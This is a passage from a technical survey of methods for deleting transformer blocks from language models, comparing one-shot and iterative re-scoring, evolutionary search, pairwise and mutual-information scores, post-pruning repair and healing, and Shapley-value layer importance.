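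For example, suppose the intact model has an accuracy of 0.40 and deleting block 23 raises it to 0.50, a relative gain of 25%. A guess at the next token is almost never right, so the correction for guessing is close to zero. Suppose also that two other blocks, one useful and one harmful, do not interact with block 23. Whether or not block 23 has been deleted, deleting the useful block lowers accuracy by 0.10 and deleting the harmful block raises it by 0.04.

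| Block | Score in the intact model | Score without block 23, original denominator | Score without block 23, updated denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Harmful | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.08 |

The useful block's score falls under both conventions, so arithmetic may explain some of block 31's drop. The fall can be large with the original denominator, because every block's score drops by the accuracy already gained. The harmful block's score stays negative under both conventions, so the blocks that went from harmful to neutral or useful must have interacted with block 23.

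The rise of block 17 is harder to judge. If accuracy had fallen below its original level by then, either convention would have inflated the scores of all useful blocks. But neither could have moved block 17 past other blocks in the ranking, because at any one step both conventions rank the blocks by the accuracy left without each one. The choice of denominator therefore does not affect which blocks the iterative procedure deletes.

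### What re-scoring gains

One-shot pruning on MathInstruct would have deleted blocks 16, 19, 21, 23, 26, 27, 28 and 29. Hinostroza and colleagues report that the model's accuracy without these blocks was 0.22. Iterative pruning removed a different set of eight, and the model's accuracy was 0.44. Four of the one-shot choices, blocks 26 to 29, are consecutive. Su and colleagues' results for nearby blocks suggest that the separate scores understate the damage from deleting consecutive blocks like these.

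The twofold difference comes from one model and one dataset, and the data behind the 0.22 figure are unpublished. Both accuracies were measured on the same dataset that was used to choose the deletions. Iterative pruning uses that dataset eight times to choose blocks, so some of its advantage might disappear on new examples.

A second experiment tests this on held-out questions. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B, using each benchmark's training questions to choose what to delete and its test questions to measure accuracy. They repeated this with each of seven importance scores. Three of these compare the model's outputs with and without a block, and the Taylor score estimates the effect of a deletion from the gradient of the loss. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks; the intact model averages 70.0.

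| Importance score | One-shot | Re-scored after each deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6 | 67.5 |
| Output norm | 53.1 | 59.5 |
| Output cosine | 51.8 | 57.6 |
| Taylor | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Output divergence | 54.7 | 57.4 |
| Cosine similarity of a block's input and output | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| Perplexity | 55.5 | 54.9 |

Re-scoring helped with five of the seven scores and made little difference with the other two. More than half of the gain for the accuracy score comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where one-shot pruning left the model near chance at 52.2% and iterative pruning left it at 84.0%. The average over the other seven benchmarks rose from 61.8 to 65.1, although one-shot pruning was slightly better on three of them. Its largest lead was on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation (74.5 against 71.5). Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that differences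 between training and test questions may explain the cases where one-shot pruning did better.

These models were not healed after pruning, and healing narrows the differences between pruning methods when a quarter of the blocks are gone. Hinostroza and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies, by He and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, in which one-shot pruning matched or beat iterative pruning. Those studies compared final accuracy but did not track how the scores changed. The study by He and colleagues used cosine similarity, and re-scoring with that metric also made little difference here.

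Choosing blocks by accuracy on one dataset can also harm the model on other tasks. With C4 as the calibration set, the iteratively pruned model averaged 50.2 on the eight benchmarks, compared with 59.7 for a model pruned by cosine similarity. With a mixture of training questions from all eight benchmarks, pruning by accuracy did better, averaging 65.0 compared with 60.1 for cosine similarity. Re-scoring after each deletion updates the ranking of blocks but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative calibration set.

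The deletion procedure can affect conclusions about what layers do, as well as the quality of the pruned model. Gromov and colleagues found that scores on reasoning tests fell as soon as they deleted deep blocks, while scores on factual questions held up, and suggested that reasoning needs the deeper layers. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA-3-8B with their accuracy score and iterative deletion, and the model kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its blocks. Much of the early loss therefore came from the choice of blocks. Part of the improvement came from re-scoring, since accuracy on HellaSwag also fell less abruptly when they recomputed cosine similarity after each deletion.

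### Why cosine scores barely move

A block's cosine score depends only on its own input and output. Deleting a block doesn't change the inputs or outputs of earlier blocks, so their scores stay the same. Later blocks receive a different input, so their scores could go up or down. In Mistral, Hinostroza and colleagues observed only small increases.

One explanation is that the residual stream grows as blocks add to it. Deleting a block leaves the stream vector shorter, so later additions rotate it slightly more. In the idealised case from the first section, a block that follows 27 equal-sized additions scores 0.0180. Removing one of those additions raises the score to 0.0187, an increase of only 4%.

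Small increases can still change which blocks get deleted if the scores are close together. On MathInstruct, block 28 started with a low cosine score, but deleting block 27 raised it enough that block 28 was kept. One-shot and iterative pruning choose the same blocks if the last candidate in the stack always has the lowest score, because deleting it doesn't change the scores of the remaining candidates. Hinostroza and colleagues describe the two methods' results on Mistral as nearly identical under cosine similarity. The methods can also delete different blocks and still have similar average results. On LLaMA-3-8B, re-scoring left the average almost unchanged but raised the MMLU result from 35.1 to 44.1.

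Stable cosine scores are weak evidence that blocks are independent, because they don't measure how later blocks use a block's output. Much of the interaction between blocks comes from that use.

### Essential blocks with low cosine scores

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a block can be essential even if its cosine score is arbitrarily low. For any set of distinct labelled inputs and any small positive number $\epsilon$, there is a transformer that labels every input correctly and has a middle block whose cosine score is $\epsilon$, the lowest in the model. Deleting that block reduces accuracy to zero.

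A simplified version of their construction has a stream of three numbers. The first two are the evidence for class 0 and class 1, and the model chooses the larger. The third has no effect on the answer. Every input belongs to class 0, and the stream starts at $(0, \delta, 0)$, where $\delta$ is small. It then passes through three blocks:

- Block 1 adds a large number $M$ in the third position, giving $(0, \delta, M)$.
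- Block 2 adds $\delta$ in the first position, giving $(\delta, \delta, M)$.
- Block 3 adds $M$ times the first number to itself and removes $M$ from the third position, giving $(\delta(M+1), \delta, 0)$.

The model correctly chooses class 0. Without block 2, block 3 has nothing to amplify, the stream ends at $(0, \delta, 0)$, and the model always chooses class 1. Block 2's cosine score is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\delta^2 + M^2}{2\delta^2 + M^2}},$$

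which approaches zero as $M$ grows relative to $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$ and $M = 10$, block 2 scores about 0.005, while blocks 1 and 3 each score about 0.9.

The construction depends on block 3 turning a tiny change into a decisive one, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. It also depends on the number that does not affect the answer. This number makes the stream long, which hides block 2's contribution, and lets the other blocks make large changes without affecting the answer. The full proof gives each class its own position in the stream and covers any number of classes.

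The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them. To see the extent of the problem in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues compared cosine scores with the change in accuracy from deleting each block alone in three trained models. They used ten datasets and 28 blocks per model, leaving out the first two and last two blocks as obvious outliers.

| Model | Correlation between cosine score and accuracy change | Share of variance explained |
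|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

The negative signs mean that deleting a block tends to reduce accuracy more if the block changes the stream more. The relationship is moderate in Pythia and weak in the other two. Cosine scores hardly vary between datasets, so they cannot predict the large differences in a block's importance between tasks. Including the outliers would probably have strengthened the correlations.

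The cosine ranking gave a block the wrong position in 93.8% of cases, compared with 96.4% for a random ranking of 28 blocks. Counting near misses as errors makes the ranking look worse than it is. Hinostroza and colleagues classed 53.6% of all cases as substantial errors.

The clearest example is layer 16 of OLMo. It has a very low cosine score, but deleting it lowers accuracy by an average of 66% over the ten datasets and reduces accuracy to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to a snowball effect like the one in the proof. The deletion result is consistent with that explanation but does not show which later blocks amplify the effect.

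### SLEB

Song and colleagues had already used re-scoring to prune models in 2024. Their method, SLEB, scores a block by the model's average next-token loss after that block is removed, so there is no denominator to choose. Subtracting the current model's loss from this score gives the block's conditional importance. The ranking stays the same because the subtracted loss is the same for every candidate.

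Song and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which blocks to remove from two OPT models. Using cosine scores from the intact model greatly increased perplexity. They attributed this to later blocks amplifying small changes, two years before the proof by Hinostroza and colleagues. One-shot pruning by loss did much better at first, but its results worsened as more blocks were removed, particularly in OPT-6.7B. Scoring the blocks again after each deletion kept perplexity lowest.

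In the intact OPT-6.7B, the seven lowest-scoring blocks were 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. When the blocks were scored again after each deletion, the procedure deleted 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order. After the first three deletions, the remaining early blocks no longer had the lowest scores, so the next three deletions came from the middle and end of the stack. The resulting model had a perplexity of 12.94 on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), compared with 10.86 for the intact model.

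Song and colleagues present avoiding long runs of deleted blocks as an advantage of re-scoring, but in LLaMA-2-70B their procedure deleted every block from 27 to 33. It removed 16 of the model's 80 blocks in total, and perplexity on C4 rose only from 5.71 to 7.31. Neighbouring blocks may often compensate for one another, but a rule against deleting neighbours would have been wrong for this model. Re-scoring instead measures how each further deletion affects the model at hand.

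### Prune and Comp

A weakness of re-scoring is that every round of scores after the first is measured on a damaged model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *PRUNE & COMP* that this damage makes later scores less reliable. They found that every block in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B increases the average size of the numbers in the residual stream, so deleting any block leaves those numbers too small for the blocks that follow.

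Their remedy is to multiply the stream by a constant $\alpha$, the average ratio between the sizes of the deleted block's output and input:

$$x_{l+1} = \alpha x_l.$$

This takes no extra computation when the model runs, because they build $\alpha$ into the existing weights. They multiply the initial token vectors and the output weights of both sublayers in every earlier block by $\alpha$. Each sublayer rescales its input before using it, so the earlier blocks compute the same things as before, but what each block adds to the stream is $\alpha$ times larger.

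Chen and colleagues tested re-scoring and compensation separately and together, using cosine scores to choose which seven of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 blocks to delete. The figures are average perplexities over three text collections.

| Method | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 8.54 |
| One-shot | 58.43 |
| Re-scoring only | 38.37 |
| Compensation only | 37.39 |
| Re-scoring and compensation | 27.16 |

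Re-scoring the blocks after each deletion cut perplexity by about a third compared with the one-shot method, even though it used cosine scores, which change little after a deletion. Those small changes must have affected which blocks the method removed, because nothing else differed between the two methods. The best of the pruned models was still far worse than the intact model.

Re-scoring alone lowered perplexity by 20.1 and compensation alone by 21.0, while the two together lowered it by 31.3. The combination is clearly better than either method alone, but its gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, although Chen and colleagues call the combined effect strongly synergistic. It also falls short in proportional terms, because independent improvements would have brought perplexity down further, to about 24.6.

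These results also don't establish that damage had been distorting the scores. Compensation improves the final model whichever blocks are missing, so the combination could produce a better model without choosing better blocks. Isolating the effect on selection would require choosing one set of blocks with compensation and another without it, then comparing the two final models after treating them the same way. The published comparison does not include this test.

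Re-scoring with compensation usually helped with other importance scores too, but not always. When Chen and colleagues used perplexity to choose which five of Qwen3-8B's 36 blocks to delete, the average score on nine question-answering tests was 64.8 with re-scoring and compensation, compared with 66.8 with one-shot pruning.

Their one-shot results also allow a rough check on SLEB. Both teams removed seven blocks from LLaMA-2-7B, scoring blocks by perplexity on 128 sequences from WikiText-2, and both measured a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText-2 for the intact model. Chen and colleagues' one-shot deletion raised it to 9.81, and Song and colleagues' re-scored deletion raised it to 9.14. The settings may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that re-scoring helps much less here than on MathInstruct, where the difference was twofold.

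### Limits of re-scoring

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tested repeated deletion on a narrow task, completing a sentence with the right person's name. Their 48-layer Mamba model is not a transformer, but its layers also add to a residual stream. By repeatedly deleting the layer whose removal did the least harm, they took out about half the layers with little effect on accuracy, and they found similar robustness in GPT-2 small. They did not compare this with one-shot deletion, so we can't tell how much re-scoring contributed.

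General pruning studies offer only indirect evidence. In *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), iterative pruning means repeated cycles of pruning and retraining, and retraining changes the remaining weights as well as their scores. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) summarises a comparison of this kind on vision models and a small language model. One-shot pruning was better at low pruning ratios and iterative pruning at high ones, with the crossover near 80% for a fixed retraining budget. The recommended method was a hybrid, with one large cut followed by small steps. This crossover may not apply to deleting whole blocks without retraining, where the experiments above found differences at around 20% to 25%.

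How long re-scoring takes depends mainly on the calibration set. Song and colleagues pruned a fifth of LLaMA-2-7B in under two minutes on one GPU, and a fifth of LLaMA-2-70B in an hour and a half on two. Hinostroza and colleagues use far more text and estimate that removing half of LLaMA-3-70B would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two newer GPUs, depending on the dataset. Less text may be enough, since the sets of important and unimportant blocks in LLaMA-3-8B were already consistent with about 500 examples.

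Even with perfectly accurate scores, iterative pruning can miss the best set of blocks because it chooses only one deletion at a time. In the previous section's example, deleting the writer, the reader, or both causes a harm of 0.5. Suppose the model also has two unrelated blocks, and deleting each causes a harm of 0.3. To remove two blocks, the procedure starts with one of these unrelated blocks. Re-scoring leaves the remaining scores unchanged, so it then removes the other, for a total harm of 0.6. Deleting the writer and reader would have caused a harm of only 0.5, but neither ever has the lowest score. Hinostroza and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that finding the best set would require a search that can reverse earlier choices.

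## Deleting several blocks at once and searching for the best set

Deleting more of a model sometimes does less harm. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2025), in *EvoPress*, report two deletions from Llama-3-8B. The first removes a set of attention and MLP sublayers and raises perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.54 to 188.01. The second removes the same sublayers plus some others, but raises perplexity only to 24.39. It also does less harm than the first on two collections of web text.

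Fixed importance scores, each zero or more, cannot explain why deleting the larger set does less harm than deleting the smaller one. The larger set contains every block in the smaller one, so its total score would be at least as high. Its predicted harm would also be at least as high, whether harm equals the total score or is some other function that rises with it.

Additivity also fails if we allow for deletions that lower the loss. After the smaller set is removed, deleting the extra sublayers lowers the loss by ln(188.01/24.39) = 2.04. If the effects were additive, deleting only the extra sublayers from the intact model would lower its loss by the same amount. That is impossible, because the intact model's loss is only ln 5.54 = 1.71 and a loss cannot fall below zero. The extra sublayers must therefore interact with those in the smaller set. The smaller set may have been counteracting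 something harmful that the extra sublayers do, but the perplexities alone are not enough to establish the cause.

### Linearity and monotonicity

Earlier pruning methods assumed either error linearity or error monotonicity. Error linearity, another name for additivity, means that deleting a set of blocks does as much harm as the sum of their scores. Error monotonicity requires only that deleting a set with a lower sum does less harm. If deleting any eight blocks did exactly twice as much harm as the sum of their scores, linearity would fail, but the eight lowest-scoring blocks would still be the best eight to delete.

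The Llama-3-8B example violates both assumptions. However, it compares sets of different sizes, and one-shot pruning needs monotonicity only among sets of the same size. Sieberling and colleagues tested this by deleting random sets of blocks from the same model. For sets of two, four and six blocks, they compared the result of deleting the whole set with the average perplexity from deleting each block alone. The average predicted the joint result well for small sets but less well as the sets grew. For sets of eight, ten and twelve, they used local scores such as cosine similarity instead, and the relationship broke down. Some of the decline may therefore come from the weakness of cosine similarity rather than the number of deletions.

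### An evolutionary search

The alternative to adding up scores is to test whole sets. There are 10.5 million ways to delete 8 of 32 blocks, far too many to run each pruned model. EvoPress tests a small fraction of the possible sets and improves its best one step by step:

1. Draw about 32 random sets of the required size, test them on a little text, and keep the best as the "parent".
2. Make 32 copies of the parent. In each copy, restore one deleted sublayer and delete a kept one of the same type, so the size stays the same. Most copies get one such swap, and the rest get two or three.
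3. Test every copy on 2,048 tokens and keep the best two.
4. Test those two and the parent on 32,768 tokens. The best of the three becomes the next parent.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations, which is 128 when deleting a quarter of 32 blocks.

Testing in stages takes about 164,000 tokens per generation. Testing all 32 copies and the parent on the longer text would take 1.08 million.

Sieberling and colleagues rate each candidate by the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the intact model. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that comes next, while KL divergence compares the whole distribution. Any change from the intact model's predictions therefore counts as harm, even an improvement. For example, Hinostroza and colleagues found in their experiments that deleting block 23 of Mistral-7B raised accuracy on maths problems, but this deletion would count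 against a candidate.

Sieberling and colleagues prove that their search quickly finds the best set if the error is linear, but their example shows that it is not. The method therefore depends on good sets differing from other good sets by only a few blocks, so that small swaps lead towards the best one. In an experiment that supports this, the search deleted twelve blocks from Mistral-7B, and perplexity on C4 was 21.12 with one swap at a time and 28.19 with fifteen.

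They also checked the search against a known answer. They grouped the 32 blocks of Llama-3-8B into sixteen adjacent pairs and tested all 8,008 ways to delete six pairs. The search found the best set in its sixth generation, after evaluating 56 models. Picking 56 sets at random would have had a 0.7% chance of including it. However, without the pairing rule there are about 226 million ways to delete twelve of the 32 blocks, and the best of them is unknown.

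### What the search deletes and gains

EvoPress often deleted blocks on both sides of the midpoint and kept the central ones, a pattern that Sieberling and colleagues call "two hills". It never deleted the first two blocks but sometimes deleted the last one. In Llama-3-8B, the eight blocks with the lowest Block Influence, a score based on cosine similarity, are instead consecutive, from 22 to 29. Deleting them raised perplexity on WikiText-2 to 5,527.54, compared with 13.99 for the blocks EvoPress chose.

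Two clusters also appear without a search. One-shot pruning by perplexity would delete blocks 8 to 12, 22, 25 and 26 from the same model. The pruned model's perplexity was 16.59 on WikiText-2 and 20.81 on C4, where it did better than EvoPress (22.83).

The advantage of searching grows with the number of deletions. The table shows perplexity on C4 for Llama-2-7B, which starts at 6.99.

| Share deleted | One-shot, by perplexity | SLEB | EvoPress |
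|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 10.44 | 8.78 | 8.67 |
| 25% | 14.08 | 12.03 | 11.99 |
| 37.5% | 26.07 | 20.91 | 19.87 |
| 50% | 87.40 | 58.56 | 40.10 |

SLEB, which scores the blocks again after each deletion, nearly matches EvoPress when up to 25% of the blocks are removed. At 25%, SLEB has the better perplexity on WikiText-2, 9.45 against 10.31. EvoPress is clearly better when half the blocks are removed, and it took 31 minutes compared with 184 for SLEB.

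Some of that advantage could come from deleting smaller units, since EvoPress deletes attention and MLP sublayers separately, while SLEB deletes whole blocks. But BlockPruner, a greedy method that also deletes sublayers, reached only 60.47 after removing slightly less than half of the model. Smaller units also help the evolutionary search. With half of Mistral-7B deleted, its perplexity on C4 was 54.15 when it deleted sublayers and 99.74 when it deleted whole blocks, compared with 3,595.71 for one-shot pruning.

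### Why greedy deletion can miss the best set

SLEB never restores a deleted block, so its choice of eight blocks always contains its choice of seven. The best set of eight need not contain the best set of seven. Su and colleagues identified the best sets by exhaustively testing deletions of two-block groups, about 53,000 pruned models in all. SLEB's procedure found the best set in 13 of 20 cases.

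Swapping can also miss the best set. In the earlier example, greedy deletion removes two unrelated blocks, for a harm of 0.6, but removing the writer and reader together does less harm, 0.5. Swapping one of the unrelated blocks for the writer raises the harm to 0.8, so EvoPress would reject that change. It has to swap both blocks at once to reach the better set, and about a third of its candidates contain two swaps.

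Beam search also reduces the risk, by keeping several partly built sets instead of one. *No Free Swap* (2026) treats its beam-search results as a sign that interactions between blocks matter in an 8-billion-parameter model. But the beam search used 406 perplexity measurements, far more than the greedy methods, so part of the difference in results may come from the extra measurements.

A third approach uses a table of pairwise interactions to estimate how much deleting each set of blocks would harm the model. Jansen and colleagues do this with their Hessian, and each estimate takes so little compute that they checked all 29 billion ways of deleting 8 of the 80 blocks in Llama-3.3-70B in about two days.

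Pairwise estimates can fail badly when a few blocks are critical. Suppose deleting any one of four blocks ruins the model, with a harm of 5, and deleting more of them does no further damage. Each pairwise interaction is then −5. The four scores add up to 20 and the six interactions to −30, so the estimated harm of deleting all four blocks is −10, as if the deletion improved the model. The sets that Su and colleagues chose using a pairwise model of this kind gave results 189 to 226,000 times worse than the best sets.

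Jansen and colleagues' estimates can't be negative, because each one is an average of squares, but their ranking is still approximate. When half the blocks in Llama-3.1-8B were deleted and the model was retrained, deleting the set ranked 17 places below the top one gave better results on all six benchmarks than deleting the top-ranked set. The lower-ranked set included block 2, near the start of the stack, while the top-ranked set included only blocks from 14 onwards. The researchers therefore recommend testing several highly ranked sets.

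### Treating a run of blocks as one unit

Another way to avoid adding up single-block scores is to score a run of consecutive blocks as a whole, as Gromov and colleagues do with the angle between the run's input and output. This accounts for how the blocks' changes combine. If one block adds a vector and the next subtracts it, the pair leaves the residual stream unchanged even though each block changes it. Considering only consecutive blocks also leaves few options to check, since a 32-block model has only 25 runs of eight. As with single blocks, though, a run with a small angle can still be essential.

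Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MI-PRUN*, score runs by mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They treat a block as unimportant if its input and output share a lot of information. Let $h_0$ be the stream before two consecutive blocks, $h_1$ the stream between them and $h_2$ the stream after them. The data processing inequality is

$$I(h_0;h_2) \le \min\big(I(h_0;h_1),\, I(h_1;h_2)\big).$$

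The separate scores thus give only an upper limit on the information that survives both blocks. Two blocks can each preserve most of the information while the pair preserves much less, so blocks that seem unimportant separately can be important together. Angles are more useful here because the angle across a run of blocks is never larger than the sum of the blocks' angles. If those angles are small enough that their sum is also small, the total change is limited.

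The mutual-information score also has a conceptual problem. A block's input over all token positions together completely determines its output, so by Zhang and colleagues' definition, every block would count as making the smallest possible transformation. Differences between blocks' scores must come from how Zhang and colleagues estimate the information, or from looking at positions separately.

Their search starts with the lowest-scoring blocks and groups them into runs of consecutive blocks. For each run, it lists other runs of the same length, drawn from the chosen blocks and the next-lowest ones. It ranks these by their summed single-block scores, measures the top candidates as whole runs, and switches to the best combination of runs that do not overlap. It repeats these steps until the set stops changing. In Llama 2 7B, the search began with blocks 23, 24, 26, 27 and 28 and ended with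 blocks 24 to 28.

With about 15% of that model removed, the average score on ten benchmarks was 63.2, compared with 51.7 for ShortGPT. Almost nine-tenths of the gain came from four classification tasks (SST-2, WSC, CB and WNLI). On four other tests, covering everyday reasoning and science questions, the gain was at most two points. In Qwen-7B the averages were nearly equal, at 65.4 and 65.1. The two methods differ in their importance score and their search, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of treating runs as units.

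The exhaustive results of Su and colleagues show the limits of deleting a single run of consecutive blocks. The table gives the extra perplexity from deleting the best such run instead of the best set of blocks, whether or not they are consecutive.

| Model | 3 groups deleted | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 28% | 77% | 588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64% | 252% | 512% | 447% |
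| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 34% | 76% | 190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 18% | not tested | not tested |

With four or more groups deleted, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs. This follows from the positive interactions between nearby blocks, because a single run contains the most nearby pairs.

Larger models can show a similar pattern. Jansen and colleagues deleted half the blocks of Llama-3.3-70B, and the model still scored 76.9 on MMLU, compared with 54.0 when the deleted blocks were a consecutive run chosen by Block Influence. When they deleted 20% or 30% of the blocks, though, Block Influence did slightly better on MMLU.

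The best set also depends on the test. Su and colleagues found that deleting sets chosen to keep perplexity low on WikiText-2 left Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B close to chance on MMLU, with scores of 24% to 28%. Deleting a quarter of the blocks by cosine similarity, which selected deep blocks, gave worse perplexity but kept MMLU scores at 67% and 68%. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that calibration matters more than the search method.

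### How repair changes the best set

All the scores so far measure the harm just after deletion, but people often repair a pruned model before using it. One method, ReplaceMe, fits a linear map that approximates a deleted run of blocks, then merges the map into the weights of the block before them. This requires no further training and does not make the pruned model larger.

Su and colleagues found that most of the disadvantage of deleting a single run of consecutive blocks disappears after this repair. One map covers the whole run, so it can compensate for much of the interaction among the deleted blocks. After repair, the best single run was the best set overall, consecutive or not, in 9 of 18 cases, and was within 5% of the best set in 13.

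The best set before repair is therefore often not the best after repair. With six groups deleted from Llama-3.1-8B, the best unrepaired set had a perplexity of 84.2, which repair lowered to 44.1. Choosing the set with the repair already in place gave 35.1. A greedy search like SLEB's, with the repair applied to every candidate, found the best set every time in two of the four models and came within 3.4% in the other two.

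### How much the choice matters after healing

Healing trains the remaining weights, so it can make up for more of the damage. Gromov and colleagues healed their pruned models with 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They compared their angle-based choice with a much simpler rule that deletes the deepest blocks except the last. The simple rule did badly on Llama-2-70B without healing, but after healing the two methods had similar scores on question-answering tests and almost identical losses.

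Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch where the blocks were removed, rather than teaching the model new knowledge. But both methods delete a run of deep blocks, so the two sets may overlap heavily. The experiment is weaker evidence of what would happen with a very different set.

Hinostroza and colleagues ran a harder test that included random deletions, averaged over five draws. They fine-tuned each model for up to ten epochs (passes through the training data) using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. The table shows accuracy after this fine-tuning, or "healing", on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

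| Share deleted | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine similarity | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | competitive (no figure given) |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

With 25% of the blocks removed, the choice of blocks hardly mattered. A random choice of 8 out of 32 blocks includes at least one of the first two in 44% of cases, so unless Hinostroza and colleagues excluded those two, healing probably made up for the loss of some blocks that are normally critical. With 50% removed, the accuracy-guided choice scored twice as high as the random one, and with 75% removed, every method did badly.

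These figures come from each model's best epoch, chosen by its score on the test questions, so they are somewhat too high. Hinostroza and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it does not change the overall pattern. The fine-tuning was also specific to each task, so the results at 25% don't show that a randomly pruned model regains its general abilities.

Retraining does not always remove the differences between selection methods, even when 25% of the blocks are deleted. Jansen and colleagues deleted 8 of 32 blocks from Llama-3.1-8B using four different methods and retrained each model for about a day on four GPUs. HellaSwag scores ranged from 31.1 to 43.2 before retraining and from 50.6 to 53.6 afterwards, so the choice of method had little lasting effect on that benchmark. MMLU scores still differed widely, ranging from 24.1 to 65.4 before retraining and from 45.2 to 65.4 afterwards.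 Su and colleagues retrained for a shorter time, using 200 LoRA steps. Compared with deleting consecutive blocks chosen by cosine similarity, their selection kept perplexity 16% to 30% lower in Llama-3.1-8B but only 1% to 2% lower in Qwen3-1.7B.

An importance score measured before healing shows how much the other blocks, with their current weights, depend on a block's output. The score need not be a lasting property of the block. If a short training run removes that dependence, the block was replaceable, even though it was important to the model before healing.

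The gap at 50% is harder to interpret. The guided choice may have kept blocks whose abilities the others could not relearn, or it may just have left a less damaged model to start training from. All the models had begun to overfit by the tenth epoch, so more passes through the same data would probably not have closed the gap. Healing both kinds of model on much more data would help separate the two explanations.

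## Averaging a layer's contribution over many sub-networks

A block's measured importance can change when other blocks are removed, so a score from any one setting may mislead. One proposed remedy is to measure each block with many different sets of other blocks removed and average the results. The usual average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

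### The Shapley value

Suppose we delete all $n$ blocks of a model one at a time, in a random order, and record how much harm each deletion adds. A block's Shapley value is the average harm it adds over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\; D(i \mid S).$$

Here $N$ is the set of all blocks, $S$ is a set of blocks already deleted, and $D(i \mid S)$ is the conditional importance of block $i$. The fraction is the share of deletion orders in which exactly the blocks in $S$ come before $i$. Adding blocks to an empty model gives the same average, because reversing a deletion order gives an order of addition.

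Two blocks can be deleted in only two orders, so each block's Shapley value is the mean of its score in the intact model and its score after the other block is deleted. For the duplicated pair in the earlier example, deleting either block alone causes a harm of 0.1 and deleting both causes 1.0. Each block's value is therefore $(0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5$, well above its intact-model score of 0.1. The writer and reader each have a value of 0.25, while the harmful block has −0.3 and its corrector 0.2. The values in each pair sum to the harm from deleting both blocks, and with more blocks they sum to the harm from deleting all of them.

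The Möbius terms from the earlier section show how the value treats interactions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\mu(T)}{|T|}.$$

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the blocks involved. If there are no interactions, it equals the intact-model score. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads by a shortened version, which adds each head's own term to half of each of its pairwise terms. The paper calculates these terms from entropies rather than deletions. The shortened version can miss groups of three or more blocks that back each other up. If any one of three blocks is enough and losing all three causes a harm of 1.0, the shortened version gives each block zero, while the full Shapley value gives each a third.

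Neuroscientists used this average before researchers applied it to language models. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005) treats a set of multiple-lesion experiments as a cooperative game, in which the undamaged parts are the players present and the system's performance is their joint score. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applies the method to every neuron and connection of an artificial network. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) applies it to 150 brain regions, with the rest of the brain counted as one additional region.

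An exact calculation needs the harm from every possible set of deletions. A 32-block model has 4.3 billion of them, so researchers sample.

### Cornerstone layers

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated Shapley values for the attention and MLP sublayers of three models, using accuracy on six question-answering tests. In each model a few early sublayers, which they named "cornerstone" layers, had much higher values than the rest. The table numbers blocks from 0. Instead of ordinary MLP sublayers, Mixtral has mixture-of-experts (MoE) sublayers, which each contain several alternative MLPs.

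| Model | Cornerstone sublayers | Top three sublayers' share of total value | Average drop without one cornerstone | Average drop without one other sublayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, MoE 0, MoE 1 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Removing one cornerstone usually reduced the Llama models to guessing. Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six tests.

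To keep the computation manageable, Zhang and colleagues removed at most four adjacent sublayers at a time. A model with 64 sublayers needs only about 250 trials this way. They argued that a model missing many layers already performs at chance, so removing another makes no difference, and that distant layers interact weakly. They acknowledged that this limit inflates the estimated contributions but expected the ranking to stay accurate.

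However, sampling only adjacent removals can change the ranking. Suppose two duplicates sit far apart in the stack, and removing an unrelated sublayer causes a harm of 0.3. Adjacent removals never take out both duplicates, so each scores 0.1 and ranks below the unrelated sublayer. Their full Shapley values are 0.5, so they should rank above it. Zhang and colleagues list sampling bias as a limitation. Their sampled models had lost no more than the equivalent of two blocks, so the averages stay close to intact-model scores. The agreement between their Shapley values and their single-layer ablations is therefore weak confirmation. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a local approximation, with a window that slides along the stack.

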